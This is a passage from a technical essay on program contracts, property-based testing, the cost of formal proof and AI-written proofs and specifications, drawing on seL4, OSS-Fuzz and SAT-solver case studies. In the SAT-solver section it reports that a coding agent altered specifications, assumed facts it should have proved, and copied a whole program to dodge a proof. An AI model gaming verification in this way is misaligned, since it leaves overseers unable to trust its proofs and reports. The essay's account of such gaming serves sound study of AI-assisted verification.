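    assert x >= 0                          # caller at fault
    r = 0
    while (r + 1) * (r + 1) <= x:
        r += 1
    assert r * r <= x < (r + 1) * (r + 1)  # isqrt at fault
    return r
```

If the loop has < in place of ≤, `isqrt(4)` stops at the second assertion with r = 1. Python has no `old`, so the programmer has to save earlier values by hand. Saving a list means copying it, because a second name for the same list would show the changed contents.

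A program can't check some conditions as written. For example, the postcondition could also require r to be at least as large as every integer k with k² ≤ x, but a program can't try every integer. Here the author can check (r+1)² > x instead, which has the same effect because squares keep growing, but not every condition has a shortcut like this.

*Checkification* (Ferreiro, Casso and colleagues, 2025) notes that termination and running cost are also harder to check during a run. A program stuck in a loop never reaches its postcondition. In Eiffel, the programmer can name a loop variant, such as x − r here, and the program checks on every pass that its value has fallen. If the programmer forgot the line `r += 1`, the check would fail after the first pass.

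### The price of a check, and what follows a failure

Checking the square root adds two multiplications to a loop that may run thousands of times. Other checks take more computation than the code they check. A binary search finds a value in a sorted list of a million numbers in about 20 steps, but confirming that the list is sorted takes 999,999 comparisons.

For this reason, developers often check contracts only during testing. Ciao, the language Ferreiro and colleagues work on, lets users switch off the checks for deployment, and Python drops all assertions when run with the `-O` option. Without the checks, a program runs as fast as it did before they were added, but violations in production go unnoticed.

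With the checks on, a contract violation in Eiffel or Python raises an exception. The program can then stop, or catch the exception and try something else. A failed precondition is easier to handle because the method hasn't started. By the time a postcondition fails, the program may already have sent a payment, and stopping won't reverse it. A wrong contract can also stop a correct program. Polikarpova and colleagues found 15 wrong contracts in a library that programmers had used for over 20 years.

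Programming languages differ in their support for contracts. According to Huang and colleagues, Java, C#, C++ and Python have long supported simple assertions but had no constructs for preconditions and postconditions. Extensions such as JML for Java and Spec# for C# add them. Eiffel, SPARK and Dafny have contracts built in, as does C++26, which Huang and colleagues called "upcoming" in February 2026. The design the C++ committee added to its draft in 2025 has preconditions and postconditions, but no class invariants or `old` values. It allows four ways to handle a contract: ignore it, report a violation and continue, report a violation and stop, or stop immediately.

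Contracts can also be written outside the program. *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (Ribeiro, 2026) adds them to the public description of a web service, so a tool can test the service without seeing its code. For a request that adds a pet to a shop's records, the precondition could be that looking up the pet's number returns "not found", and the postcondition could be that the same lookup now returns the pet.

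### Strong contracts against ordinary ones

Polikarpova and colleagues measured how much the strength of a contract matters. They tested two versions of 21 classes from EiffelBase, Eiffel's standard library of lists, trees and other data structures. Both versions had the same code, but one kept the library's ordinary contracts and the other had strong postconditions and invariants, which describe the whole result wherever possible. A tool called the methods with random inputs, about 87 million times in all, and used the contracts to decide whether each result was right.

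One method, `merge_right`, inserts a second list after the current position in the first. Its ordinary postcondition requires the new length to be the sum of the old lengths and the position to stay the same. If the position is before the first element, merging "un" into "fold" should give "unfold". The library gives "funold", which has the right length. The strong postcondition rejects "funold" because it specifies the new sequence: the first list's elements up to the position, then the second list, then the rest of the first list.

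| Result of the random tests | Ordinary contracts | Strong contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the code | 48 | 103 |
| Faults that only these contracts exposed | 7 | 62 |
| Failures caused by an earlier, unnoticed fault | 12 | 1 |
| Wrong contracts | 15 | 0 |
| Size of the contracts relative to the code | 0.20 | 0.46 |

The library's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 distinct faults. The researchers had already spent a week testing and correcting their strong contracts, so the zero in the fourth row doesn't mean that such contracts are easy to get right.

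Clauses that say what a method may change revealed eleven faults. For `merge_right`, the single line `modify sequence` means that everything else must stay the same. A tool turns this line into ordinary postconditions that would be tedious to write by hand.

Writing the contracts took one person about a month, in addition to the week of testing. Polikarpova and colleagues estimate that this work found about four faults per working day. The rate is about two and a half per day when counting only the 62 faults that the ordinary contracts missed.

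The strong contracts didn't slow the tests down overall. In the same time, the tool ran 44 million tests with them and 43 million with the ordinary contracts. But a strong contract often has to read a whole list or tree, and for one class the number of tests fell from 4.3 million to 0.9 million. Random tests mostly build small structures, so a program with long lists in production could slow down much more.

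The code in the study was also well suited to strong contracts. A strong contract for a list is short because a list corresponds to a mathematical sequence, whereas the rules of an income tax have no such counterpart. The researchers repeated the exercise on a smaller scale in C#, where a student spent 58 hours learning the method and writing contracts for nine classes. Tests then exposed nine faults, but the library's developers never confirmed them.

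### What programmers write when nobody asks for more

*Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) examined 21 open-source projects in Eiffel, C# and Java, selected because they used contracts. In 14 of them, at least 35% of the public methods had a precondition or postcondition on average. The projects' programmers were keener on contracts than most, and several of the projects were verification tools.

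Even so, most of their contracts were very simple. The most common condition was that a reference is not null, meaning that it points to an actual object. In the C# projects, 80% to 96% of preconditions contained this check, and in all but one of the Java projects, at least 88% did. Preconditions and postconditions almost never included a condition on every element of a collection, though the count may miss some, since a contract can call a function that loops over the elements.

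Method bodies also changed far more often than their contracts. Estler and colleagues take this as a sign of good design, in which interfaces stay stable while the code behind them changes. Weak contracts would produce the same pattern, because a condition such as "the result is not null" still holds after almost any rewrite.

Both studies are from the same research group, which includes Bertrand Meyer, the designer of Eiffel. The strong contracts exposed 62 faults that ordinary ones missed, but programmers left to themselves write ordinary ones. Models could change this by writing the strong contracts. Lahiri reports that model-written postconditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection from large Java projects.

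### Properties and generated inputs

A runtime check waits for a caller to supply the input that breaks the program. Property-based testing goes looking for it. The programmer writes a property that should hold for all valid inputs, and a generator that produces such inputs. QuickCheck made the method popular in Haskell, and Hypothesis is the main tool for Python:

```python
@given(st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=10**6))
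def test_isqrt(x):
    r = isqrt(x)
    assert r * r <= x < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
```

Hypothesis runs this test on 100 inputs by default. If one fails, the tool looks for a smaller input that still fails, which makes the fault easier to understand. For the loop with < in place of ≤, it could reduce a failing input of 144 to 1.

Whether random tests find the fault depends on how the generator chooses numbers. The faulty loop is wrong only on positive perfect squares, and there are 1,000 of those up to a million. If every number in that range were equally likely, 100 draws would miss the fault about nine times in ten. If the range were 1 to 100, which contains ten perfect squares, 100 draws would miss it about once in 38,000 attempts. Generators therefore do better if they favour small and unusual values.

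A property can be weaker than a full contract. For example, it can require that decoding an encoded message gives back the original, or that sin(π − x) equals sin x. It can also compare two calls, which a postcondition on a single call can't do. A tax function, for instance, can be tested for the rule that earning one more unit never adds more than one unit of tax.

### Bugs and false alarms from model-written properties

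Thinking of good properties is hard, but models can now do part of this work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that reads a Python module, looks for properties claimed in the code or documentation, and writes Hypothesis tests for them. If a test fails, the agent decides whether the program or the test is wrong, then reports a bug or revises the test.

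The researchers ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 packages, and it reported 984 bugs. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports and judged 56% to be real bugs, but only 32% to be worth sending to the developers. They drew the 50 from the 80% of reports that the model ranked highest, so the rate for all 984 is probably lower. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score on a later ranking, 18 were real bugs.

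Each report cost $5.56 on average. The researchers calculate about $10 per real bug, which works out to about $17 per bug worth reporting, not counting the time people spend reading false reports.

One real bug was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a random distribution that should never produce negative numbers sometimes did. Another report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent tested whether Easter always falls on a Sunday, and for the Julian calendar the function sometimes returned another day. The property was reasonable, but the developers replied that the behavior was intended, because the date belongs to a different calendar. They agreed that it was confusing.

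Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten larger programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compilers GCC and Clang. The researchers sent 180 bug reports to the developers:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed, new | 65 |
| Confirmed, already reported by someone else | 44 |
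| Rejected | 3 |
| No answer yet | 68 |

The three rejections understate the number of false alarms, because another model had already discarded failures it considered false, and the researchers read and reproduced each bug before reporting it. In a separate part of the study, people examined 30 unfiltered test failures and judged nine to be real. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Even so, most failures of a model-written property probably come from a mistake in the test.

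Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 were wrong results rather than crashes, so a tool that only watches for crashes would have missed them. One of the 156 was in cronie, which runs jobs at set times. According to its manual, `*/2` in the weekday field means every second day from Sunday, so a job with that setting shouldn't run on a Monday, but a companion program that lists the scheduled times included midnight on Monday.

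The study also shows two ways to miss a fault. First, some behaviour never appears in the output. For example, cronie doesn't report whether it read a line as a setting or as a job. The agent worked around this by first writing 1,000 settings, the most that cronie allows, so that one more would cause an error. Second, an agent can find a fault but fail to cover it in the final test. In one session on the machine-learning library PyTorch, the agent reported a failure for a certain kind of input, but its final test no longer generated that input, so anyone who kept only the test would miss the fault.

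### Properties as feedback to the model

A model can also use a failed property to repair its code. In *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025), one agent writes a program and a second derives properties from the task description. The second agent first tries its properties on the public example tests and then adds them as checks inside the program. After a failure, the first agent receives the input, the wrong output and the violated property.

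The public tests can expose a property that rejects a correct answer, as r² = x does for the input 8, but not one that is too weak and accepts wrong answers, because a weak property still passes on every correct example. Maaz and colleagues describe a system by He and colleagues with the same two roles and say that it worked better than feedback from example tests, but they give no figures.

### A proved model as the judge

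To find the cronie fault, the agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual page and compared the model's list of times with cronie's. Nobody had proved anything about that model. The developers of Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may do what in an application, make the same kind of comparison, but they prove properties of their model first.

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how the developers write a short, readable version of Cedar in Lean and prove its main correctness and security properties. Customers use a separate Rust version, which the developers test against the Lean version instead of proving it correct. In this differential random testing, a tool generates random inputs, runs both versions on them and reports any difference. For parts of the Rust code that have no counterpart in the Lean version, the developers write ordinary property-based tests.

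The integer square root shows what this can achieve. The model could be the counting loop, with its proof, and the production version could round down the processor's fast square root, which in Python is `int(math.sqrt(x))`. The two agree on every input up to 4,503,599,761,588,223. For the next number, 67,108,865² − 1, the fast version returns 67,108,865, which is one too high, because the processor keeps only about 16 digits.

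A comparison on inputs up to a million would never find this. Even a generator that drew numbers of the right size would rarely hit it, since just above the point where errors begin, only about one input in 134 million gives a wrong answer. A generator that mostly picks numbers next to perfect squares would find it almost at once. Cedar's developers say they designed their generators carefully so that the inputs reach most of the code and no one kind of input dominates.

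The proofs and the comparison each uncovered subtle bugs before release. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduces the language, describes the random testing as extensive.

The arrangement lets the developers change the Rust code without repairing a proof each time. But a difference between the two versions doesn't show which one is wrong, and if both contain the same misreading, the comparison won't reveal it.

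### Tests from failed proofs

A failed proof can also produce a test. When a verifier can't prove a contract, its solver has usually found values that seem to violate it, but these are buried in hundreds of lines of internal output. Huang and colleagues built Proof2Test, a tool for Eiffel that turns these values into a test a programmer can run.

In one example, a method should find the largest element of an array but stops one element too early. The verifier reports only that the postcondition "may be violated". The solver's first counterexample is an array of 11,800 elements. The tool then requests smaller and smaller ones until it reaches [0, 1], for which the method returns 0 instead of 1. On 20 small programs, the whole process took less than half a second on average.

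The test also helps to distinguish between the two causes of a failed proof. For the square root loop with <, a test on the input 4 would fail, which suggests that the code is wrong. For the correct loop without its invariant, a test on 8 would pass, which suggests that only an annotation is missing. Huang and colleagues report that a small share of their generated tests passed, usually because the specification was incomplete.

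The same group uses failed proofs to build test suites for programs that work. Their tool inserts a statement that is always false into every branch of a program, so the verifier fails in each one and supplies an input that reaches it. This takes about half a second for a small program and covers every reachable branch. The method also works without contracts, but then the tests have no independent specification of the right output to check against.

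Another of their tools suggests repairs to the code or the contract and keeps only those that pass the verifier. It found a passing repair for 66 of 80 failed proofs, but programmers accepted a repair for only 30. In the other 36 cases, the repairs made the code and the contract agree, but not in a way that programmers accepted.

### Most of the benefit for a fraction of the cost?

Polikarpova and colleagues say that testing against strong contracts is in a "sweet spot" between effort and benefit. It fairly clearly takes less effort than full proof, since their contracts were about half the size of the code, while the proofs they cite needed 1.5 to 9 times as much specification as code.

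The benefit is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many faults were left. The ordinary contracts had seemed effective until the strong ones more than doubled the number of faults found, and a proof might have found still more. Naziri and colleagues report that in GCC and Clang, their property-based tests caused four crashes and a specialised tool, MetaMut, caused 23, with none in common. When two searches find entirely different faults, there are probably many more to find. The evidence is weaker here, though, because the property-based tests weren't designed to find crashes and targeted only 30 features of each compiler.

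To test the claim, researchers would need to apply each method, with the same budget, to programs with a known set of faults and then attempt a full proof, which none of these studies does.

Tests and runtime checks can also find faults that a proof assumes are absent, because they run the real program with its compiler and libraries. Testing with random inputs exposed the memory error in Lean's runtime that no theorem about lean-zip covered. Most of the faults that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems were also in the code around the proved part.

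Testing is weakest against faults that appear only on rare inputs or in a rare order of events, such as a crash between two writes to a disk. If Polikarpova and colleagues had run all 87 million of their tests on the fast square root, with random inputs just above the first one that gives a wrong answer, they would have had a roughly even chance of finding a mistake. A fault that rare may never matter in everyday use, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, and anyone who reads the code can work out that 67,108,865² − 1 is worth trying.

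## What does it cost to write, prove and maintain a specification?

Besides the code, a verified program needs a specification, a proof that the code meets it, and repairs to both after a change. For the integer square root, the specification takes two lines and the proof needs two loop invariants. In larger systems, the proof has usually taken far more work than the specification. Language models now write much of the proof, and in several projects from 2026 this seems to have reduced the human effort to a small fraction of what it used to be, though hardly any of the evidence comes from controlled comparisons.

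### Twenty lines of proof for each line of C

The best-documented case is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides what each program may do. As Zhang et al. explain in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), its proof connects an abstract specification to a more detailed executable one, and that one to the C code. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proofs connecting these layers have around 165,000 lines. Libraries, frameworks and generated proofs bring the total to about 200,000.

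Klein and colleagues, who verified the seL4 kernel, reported in 2009 that the proof took about 20 person-years. Nine of those went into tools, libraries and frameworks that other projects could use, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) also gives 20 person-years for the verification, while *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, gives about 12, probably because it doesn't count the tools.

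The abstract specification has about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code, but it took only four person-months. The proof took 11 person-years, 33 times as much effort. That ratio understates the work the specification required, because some of the 11 person-years went into correcting it. The first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes in the specification, many of them because the design was wrong.

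The table compares seL4 with two other systems. IronFleet's developers reported their figures in 2015, and the 3.7 person-years cover both developing the method and building two systems with it. The last column gives person-years per thousand lines of code.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Person-years | Per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, without tools and libraries | 8,700 | 165,000 | 19 | 11 | 1.3 |
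| seL4, with tools and libraries | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 | 20 | 2.3 |
| IronFleet | 5,100 | 39,300 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| CompCert | 6,000 | 32,000 | 5.3 | – | – |

The CompCert row uses the counts in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of 8 for the same compiler, so these numbers depend on what one counts as proof. The ratios are also a poor guide to which tools are best. CompCert's developers wrote it in Coq's own language, where one line can replace several lines of C. IronFleet's proofs are in Dafny, whose solver fills in many steps that the seL4 team had to write out.

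*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* reports a cost of $350 per line for seL4, or about $3 million for the kernel. It calls this too expensive for most systems, especially a complete operating system, which would be far larger.

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, describes two findings from seL4. Proof effort grows in proportion to proof length, and proof length grows with the square of the size of the property being proved. Together, these findings imply that a specification twice as long takes about four times as much work to prove.

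*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* uses this quadratic relationship to argue for small modules with simple specifications. If a specification of size s splits into ten independent parts, the total proof effort is 10 × (s/10)² = s²/10, a tenth of the original s². That is the best case, because the parts also need specifications for how they interact. The rule comes from proofs written by people and may not hold for proofs written by models.

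### What tests cost by comparison

Programmers rarely record how long a test takes to write, but Beller and colleagues monitored 2,443 software engineers in their programming environments over two and a half years. The engineers spent about a quarter of their time on tests, although they thought it was half.

If a quarter of the developers' effort went into tests and the rest into the program, tests added a third to the effort of writing the program. The seL4 proof took five times as much effort as designing and programming the kernel, or nine times if the tools are included. The comparison is rough because it sets ordinary developers, half of whom wrote no tests, against a research team working on a kernel. The proof also gives much stronger guarantees than tests do. Still, a gap of this size explains why most projects that could have used formal proof never considered it.

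Contracts without a proof fall in between. Polikarpova and colleagues needed about a month to write theirs for 21 library classes.

### When the code or the intent changes

A programmer who replaces the counting loop in the integer square root with Newton's method can leave the contract and the example tests unchanged. Proofs about callers still hold, but the function itself needs a new proof. Newton's method usually starts with a value of r that is too large and works down, so r² ≤ x is no longer an invariant. The new loop needs the invariant (r+1)² > x, and proving that each pass preserves it takes nontrivial algebra.

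A change of intent is different. Suppose the user now wants the whole number nearest the square root of x, instead of the largest one whose square is at most x. The answer for 8 changes from 2 to 3, and the answer for 2 is still 1, so one of the two example tests needs a new output. The contract needs a new postcondition, and every proof that relied on r² ≤ x may fail. For example, one caller might use the function to find the side of the largest square patio that x tiles can cover. With 8 tiles, it would now get 3, which needs 9 tiles. The caller's proof correctly fails and shows the programmer where the change does harm, which tests of the square root function alone would not do.

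seL4's developers added reply capabilities, which are permissions that let one program answer another's request. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* reports that re-verification took around a person-year. That is nearly half the effort it took to design and program the whole kernel.

The seL4 proofs have also grown. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) puts them at well over a million lines. The paper aims to prove that programs on seL4 can't leak secrets through the time that operations take. Reproving even part of the existing work was infeasible, so the new proof had to disturb it as little as possible. It therefore began with a separate model and left the existing specifications unchanged.

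Contracts probably take less work to maintain than proofs. In the projects that Estler and colleagues examined, method bodies changed far more often than their contracts. When a body changes but its contract doesn't, only the proof needs repair.

Proofs can also break when the program hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a small memory-copying library that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier in SPARK, a version of the Ada language with contracts and a verifier. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the verifier searched for proofs differently and could no longer complete this one. Ochem knew that to fix it he had to run the verifier, find the failing checks, allow more time and add hints. He estimated that this would take several days and put it off for years.

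### An hour instead of several days

Ochem eventually gave the job to a coding agent, along with his blog post about the original proof. After some discussion of strategy, the agent repaired the proof in about an hour. It spent most of that time running the verifier, which costs much less than running a large model. Ochem then asked it to make the proof easier to check, and it cut the time limit for each check from 600 seconds to 120.

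Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, and he describes one success on code that already contained a detailed explanation of why it was correct. His figure of several days is an estimate for work he never did. But his account is consistent with what is known about this kind of task. The contract was fixed and known to be right, the old hints showed roughly how the proof should go, and the verifier reported exactly which checks failed.

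Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that proofs suit models well because a small, reliable program checks each proof and rejects the bad ones, however much nonsense the model produces. Nobody has to read the proof, so even a very long one creates no work for a reviewer. This argument doesn't apply to specifications, because no program can reject a specification for describing the wrong behavior.

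### A hundred and eighty million lines

The largest project so far is a collaboration between Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software.

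A library in OSS-Fuzz comes with fuzz tests, which are short programs that pass arbitrary bytes to one of its functions. For a C version of the integer square root, a fuzz test could look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    uint32_t x;
    if (size < sizeof x) return 0;
    memcpy(&x, data, sizeof x);
    uint64_t r = isqrt(x);
    assert(r * r <= x && x < (r + 1) * (r + 1));
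    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer can try only some of the possible inputs, so Anthropic and Theorem wanted a proof that covered all of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs for 239 fuzz tests and that the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checked them. Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks.

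The specifications took little effort to write because nobody had to decide what the 123 libraries should do. Each fuzz test already recorded what its author expected, and the project turned that expectation into a mathematical property. EconoTimes credits this step to Anthropic, while RBC-Ukraine's news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* credits it to Claude.

The value of such a proof depends on the assertions in the fuzz test. With the `assert` line above, the proof would establish the full contract for every 32-bit number. Without that line, a function that always returns 0 would pass, because it never crashes. A proof that a program can't crash is still very valuable when attackers exploit crashes and memory errors, but it doesn't show that the output is right.

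The guarantee has other limits. EconoTimes reports that the proofs cover single-threaded RISC-V programs that run with a fixed amount of memory, and that they rely on a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. They don't cover other functions in the same libraries, and they don't directly apply to programs compiled for other processors. Claude also patched bugs it found, and a proof about patched code protects only the people who install the patch. Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove.

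Some of those bugs would have been very hard to find by testing. RBC-Ukraine mentions one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers keep inputs small so that they can try many of them, and would be unlikely to trigger this bug.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the project's total in its headline, which allows a rough comparison with seL4. The total averages about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 fuzz tests, nearly four times the length of the whole seL4 proof of 2009. The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines per person-year, and at that pace the total would have taken 18,000 person-years.

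No team of people would have done it that way, though. Proofs about compiled code have to follow individual processor instructions, which probably accounts for much of the length, and a model doesn't need to keep its proofs short. Even the total is uncertain. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. Lines of proof were a fair measure of effort when people typed them, but they no longer are. The computing bill would be a better measure, but EconoTimes gives no figure for it.

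### A solver written from specifications alone

Anthropic's project started with finished libraries and ready-made fuzz tests, whereas *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes a new program. Spiwack wrote its specifications and had a coding agent write nearly all the code and all the proofs. He has a doctorate in the field and works for a consultancy that, by his own account, has services to sell.

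The program was a small SAT solver, which decides whether a logical formula can be true. For "a or b, and not a", it should answer yes, with a false and b true. The solver's contract is simple. If it answers yes, the values it gives must make the formula true, and if it answers no, no values can make the formula true. The proof, however, depended on an invariant of about 50 lines about the solver's internal state, and Spiwack forgot parts of it. The agent would spend a long time trying to prove something that didn't hold, then he would correct the invariant and the agent would start again.

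The finished work includes a proof file of more than 7,000 lines that Spiwack says he doesn't understand. He guesses that generating the proofs cost about a hundred times as much as generating the program. He usually used up his weekly allowance for the model in under two days, and a cheaper model gave disastrous results.

He found the work much faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but he thinks he would have finished sooner if he had written the program by hand without a proof. Part of the delay came from reading the agent's code, which he had to do because the contract didn't cover speed and the agent would make an algorithm slower to simplify the proof. The agent also altered specifications and assumed facts that it should have proved. Once it copied the entire program to avoid proving a rewritten version correct.

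Spiwack was most impressed by how the agent repaired broken proofs. A small change to one data type can break proofs in many files, and the agent worked through them without being told where to look. When a proof failed because a supporting fact was missing elsewhere, the agent added it there. Spiwack calls this a relief from one of the biggest burdens of formal proof. His account agrees with what Ochem found, and he has no commercial interest in a verifier.

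This was one person's experiment with one small program and no control. It is also limited evidence about the effort of writing specifications, because the 50 lines that caused the trouble describe how the solver works inside and were needed more for the proof than for users. A user's requirements for a SAT solver fit in a sentence or two. In the vericoding experiments, models wrote the invariants themselves, and a better agent might have done so here. On the other hand, Spiwack found that the solver's parser and command line had no real specification, so he had to judge those parts by other means.

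### What the work costs in money

Published costs for model-written proofs are rare and range from cents to thousands of dollars. Silva and colleagues' agent completed its certificates about Dafny contracts for roughly 27 cents each. Those proofs concern short methods, and each addresses a narrow question about a single contract.

A blog post on Fiducia describes an attempt at a single Rocq proof that cost about $3,000 in April 2026. Claude ran for four days, sometimes as several agents in parallel, and compiled its attempts more than 3,000 times. It produced some useful work, including about 1,000 lines of groundwork that the author considered well designed, but it never completed the last steps, and five lemmas (supporting facts that the proof relies on) remained unproved. A person who gets stuck on a proof can often tell that the approach is wrong, but the agent kept producing scripts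 that looked nearly right, and each one cost money.

Other figures compare the cost of real work with an estimate of what the alternative would have cost. Vaughan (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, summarises a paper of the same name by Tobias Philipp, who supervised an agent while it wrote 77,700 lines of SPARK for encryption and secure communication. The verifier proved 49,280 separate conditions. Supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand would have, but the cost by hand must be an estimate, because nobody verified the same code that way. The comparison also leaves out the cost of running the model. The proofs missed several critical defects, so they didn't provide everything that a user might expect from verified software.

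In July 2025, researchers at Category, a company that develops blockchain software, spent four person-weeks proving in Rocq that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its basic fee when it runs. They now say they wouldn't be surprised if agents could do more than 95% of this work automatically. That would leave about a day's work for a person, but nobody has tested the estimate by repeating the proof with agents.

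None of these projects ran a controlled comparison, which would give the same verification task to people with and without an agent and record their hours, the computing bill, and how many finished. The published cases may also be better than the average attempt, because people tend to write about surprising successes and firms have a reason to. Fiducia's failure and Spiwack's mixed result offset this a little.

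### Is the specification now the expensive part?

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to the specification, the model of the system, and the choice of assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells expertise in all three, but the arithmetic supports their argument.

In seL4, the abstract specification took 4 person-months and the proof 132, so the specification was 3% of the combined effort. If models had cut the proof effort by a factor of 20, the proof would have taken 6.6 person-months, and the specification's share would have risen to 38%. With a factor of 40, the specification would have been the larger part, at 55%, even though it still took 4 person-months. If the proof had taken no effort at all, those 4 person-months would have remained, so the total could not have fallen by more than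 a factor of 34.

Whether specifications have also become easier to produce depends on where they come from. They take very little work when something that already exists defines the right behaviour, as fuzz tests did for Anthropic. In *lf-lean*, Theorem used AI to translate 1,276 pieces of Rocq into Lean. A translation is correct if it means the same as the original, so a tool generated the specification for each one. Theorem estimates that people would have needed three person-months for the translation and 2.5 person-years for the proofs. Similarly, an existing function can serve as the specification for a faster version.

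New software has no such source. A model can draft the contract in seconds, but *VerusEval* showed that models' drafts are often wrong. Someone then has to read the draft, which can be a thousand lines of Lean for a full cryptographic protocol, according to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*.

There is decent evidence that proofs are taking less work to write. It comes from several independent projects in different languages, and even Spiwack, who doubts that programming this way has much of a future, agrees. How much less work is unclear, because the large reported reductions are based on estimates. The evidence that specifications still take as much work to write is much weaker. It comes mainly from one experimenter and a company that writes specifications for a living, and nobody seems to have timed people writing specifications before and after they had models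 to help.

If proofs take less work, specifications may too. In seL4, attempts at the proof led to hundreds of corrections to the specification, but these came only as fast as people could write the proof by hand. Spiwack's agent also found gaps in his invariant by attempting a proof. When it concluded that something couldn't be proved, it gave him a counterexample and answered questions about it. Someone who can try proving a draft specification in an afternoon will find such mistakes much sooner than someone who has to wait months. This only helps when the draft conflicts with the code or with itself.

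## How can a person check that a specification says what was meant?

A contract can be consistent with itself and with the code and still describe the wrong program. Lahiri argues that only the user can decide whether it is right, because what they want exists only in their head. Users do have the final say, but they may not judge contracts well. In experiments, people often approved formal statements that allowed the outcome they were trying to rule out.

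Some users also haven't decided what they want. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pattern that should match the countries of North America. There is no standard answer to whether that includes the Caribbean, so the user has to decide before anyone can check the pattern.

### Faults a tool can find before asking anyone

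A solver can search for an input-output pair that meets a contract and another that breaks it. If either doesn't exist, the contract is faulty regardless of what the user wants. Other faults show up only when the contract is checked against examples, and some only when the user objects.

| Contract for the integer square root | Fault | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| r² ≤ x and r² > x | No result meets it | A solver alone |
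| `true` | Every result meets it | A solver alone |
| r ≥ 0 and r² = x | Rejects 2 as the answer for 8 | A correct example: 8 gives 2 |
| r² ≤ x | Accepts 0 as the answer for 8 | A wrong example: 8 must not give 0 |
| r² ≤ x < (r+1)² | None, unless the user wanted the nearest whole number | The user: 8 should give 3 |

*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) builds such checks into a system that turns English descriptions into contracts. A model first writes the top-level condition, using English descriptions for any parts it has not yet defined. It then defines those parts one at a time, and the solver Z3 checks the unfinished contract after each step.

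In one task, a bomb clears a row and a column of a grid, and the program must find a position from which it destroys every wall. Suppose the model numbers the rows and columns from 0, but the user's example has a 1×1 grid with the bomb at (1,1). The contract doesn't yet define what the bomb destroys, so the solver tries every possibility. None of them fits the example, because the only valid row and column number is 0. The tool can therefore report this mistake to the model before the contract is complete.

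The table shows how many acceptable contracts GPT-4.1-mini produced. A contract counted as acceptable if it accepted all the correct outputs tested and rejected more than half of the wrong ones. APPS is a set of competitive-programming problems.

| Method | HumanEval+ (164 tasks) | APPS (127 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| nl2postcond, better of two prompts | 86 | 24 |
| Expecto, checking only syntax and types | 85 | 35 |
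| Also checking for contradictory and trivial contracts | 93 | 40 |
| Also checking three correct examples | 103 | 59 |

Three examples helped more than the logical checks, especially on the harder problems. But the standard was lenient, because the wrong outputs were correct answers to other inputs. The half-contract r² ≤ x would reject the wrong outputs that are too large, perhaps half of them, so it would come close to passing. Lee and Heo also point out that users typically supply only correct outputs, which can't show that a contract also accepts wrong ones.

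Expecto wrote contracts for 501 methods in a test on real Java bugs from Defects4J. Only 42 of the contracts accepted the correct behaviour and caught the bug, compared with 14 for the better nl2postcond prompt. Another 401 accepted the correct behaviour but missed the bug.

One contract that did detect a bug is itself faulty. The method counts the ways to choose k items from n, and its documentation gives 66 as the largest n for which every result fits in a 64-bit integer. Expecto's contract treats any larger n as invalid and requires the method to return nothing for it. But some results for larger n also fit, such as the 67 ways to choose one item from 67. Lee and Heo describe the contract as accurate, and a reader who sees 66 in both the documentation and the contract could easily agree.

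They also say that users can easily check the extracted contracts, but their evaluation included no users. To check their contract for deciding whether two squares overlap, a user has to understand a geometric algorithm, because one of the contract's eight definitions counts how often a ray crosses the edges of a shape.

### How accurately people read logic

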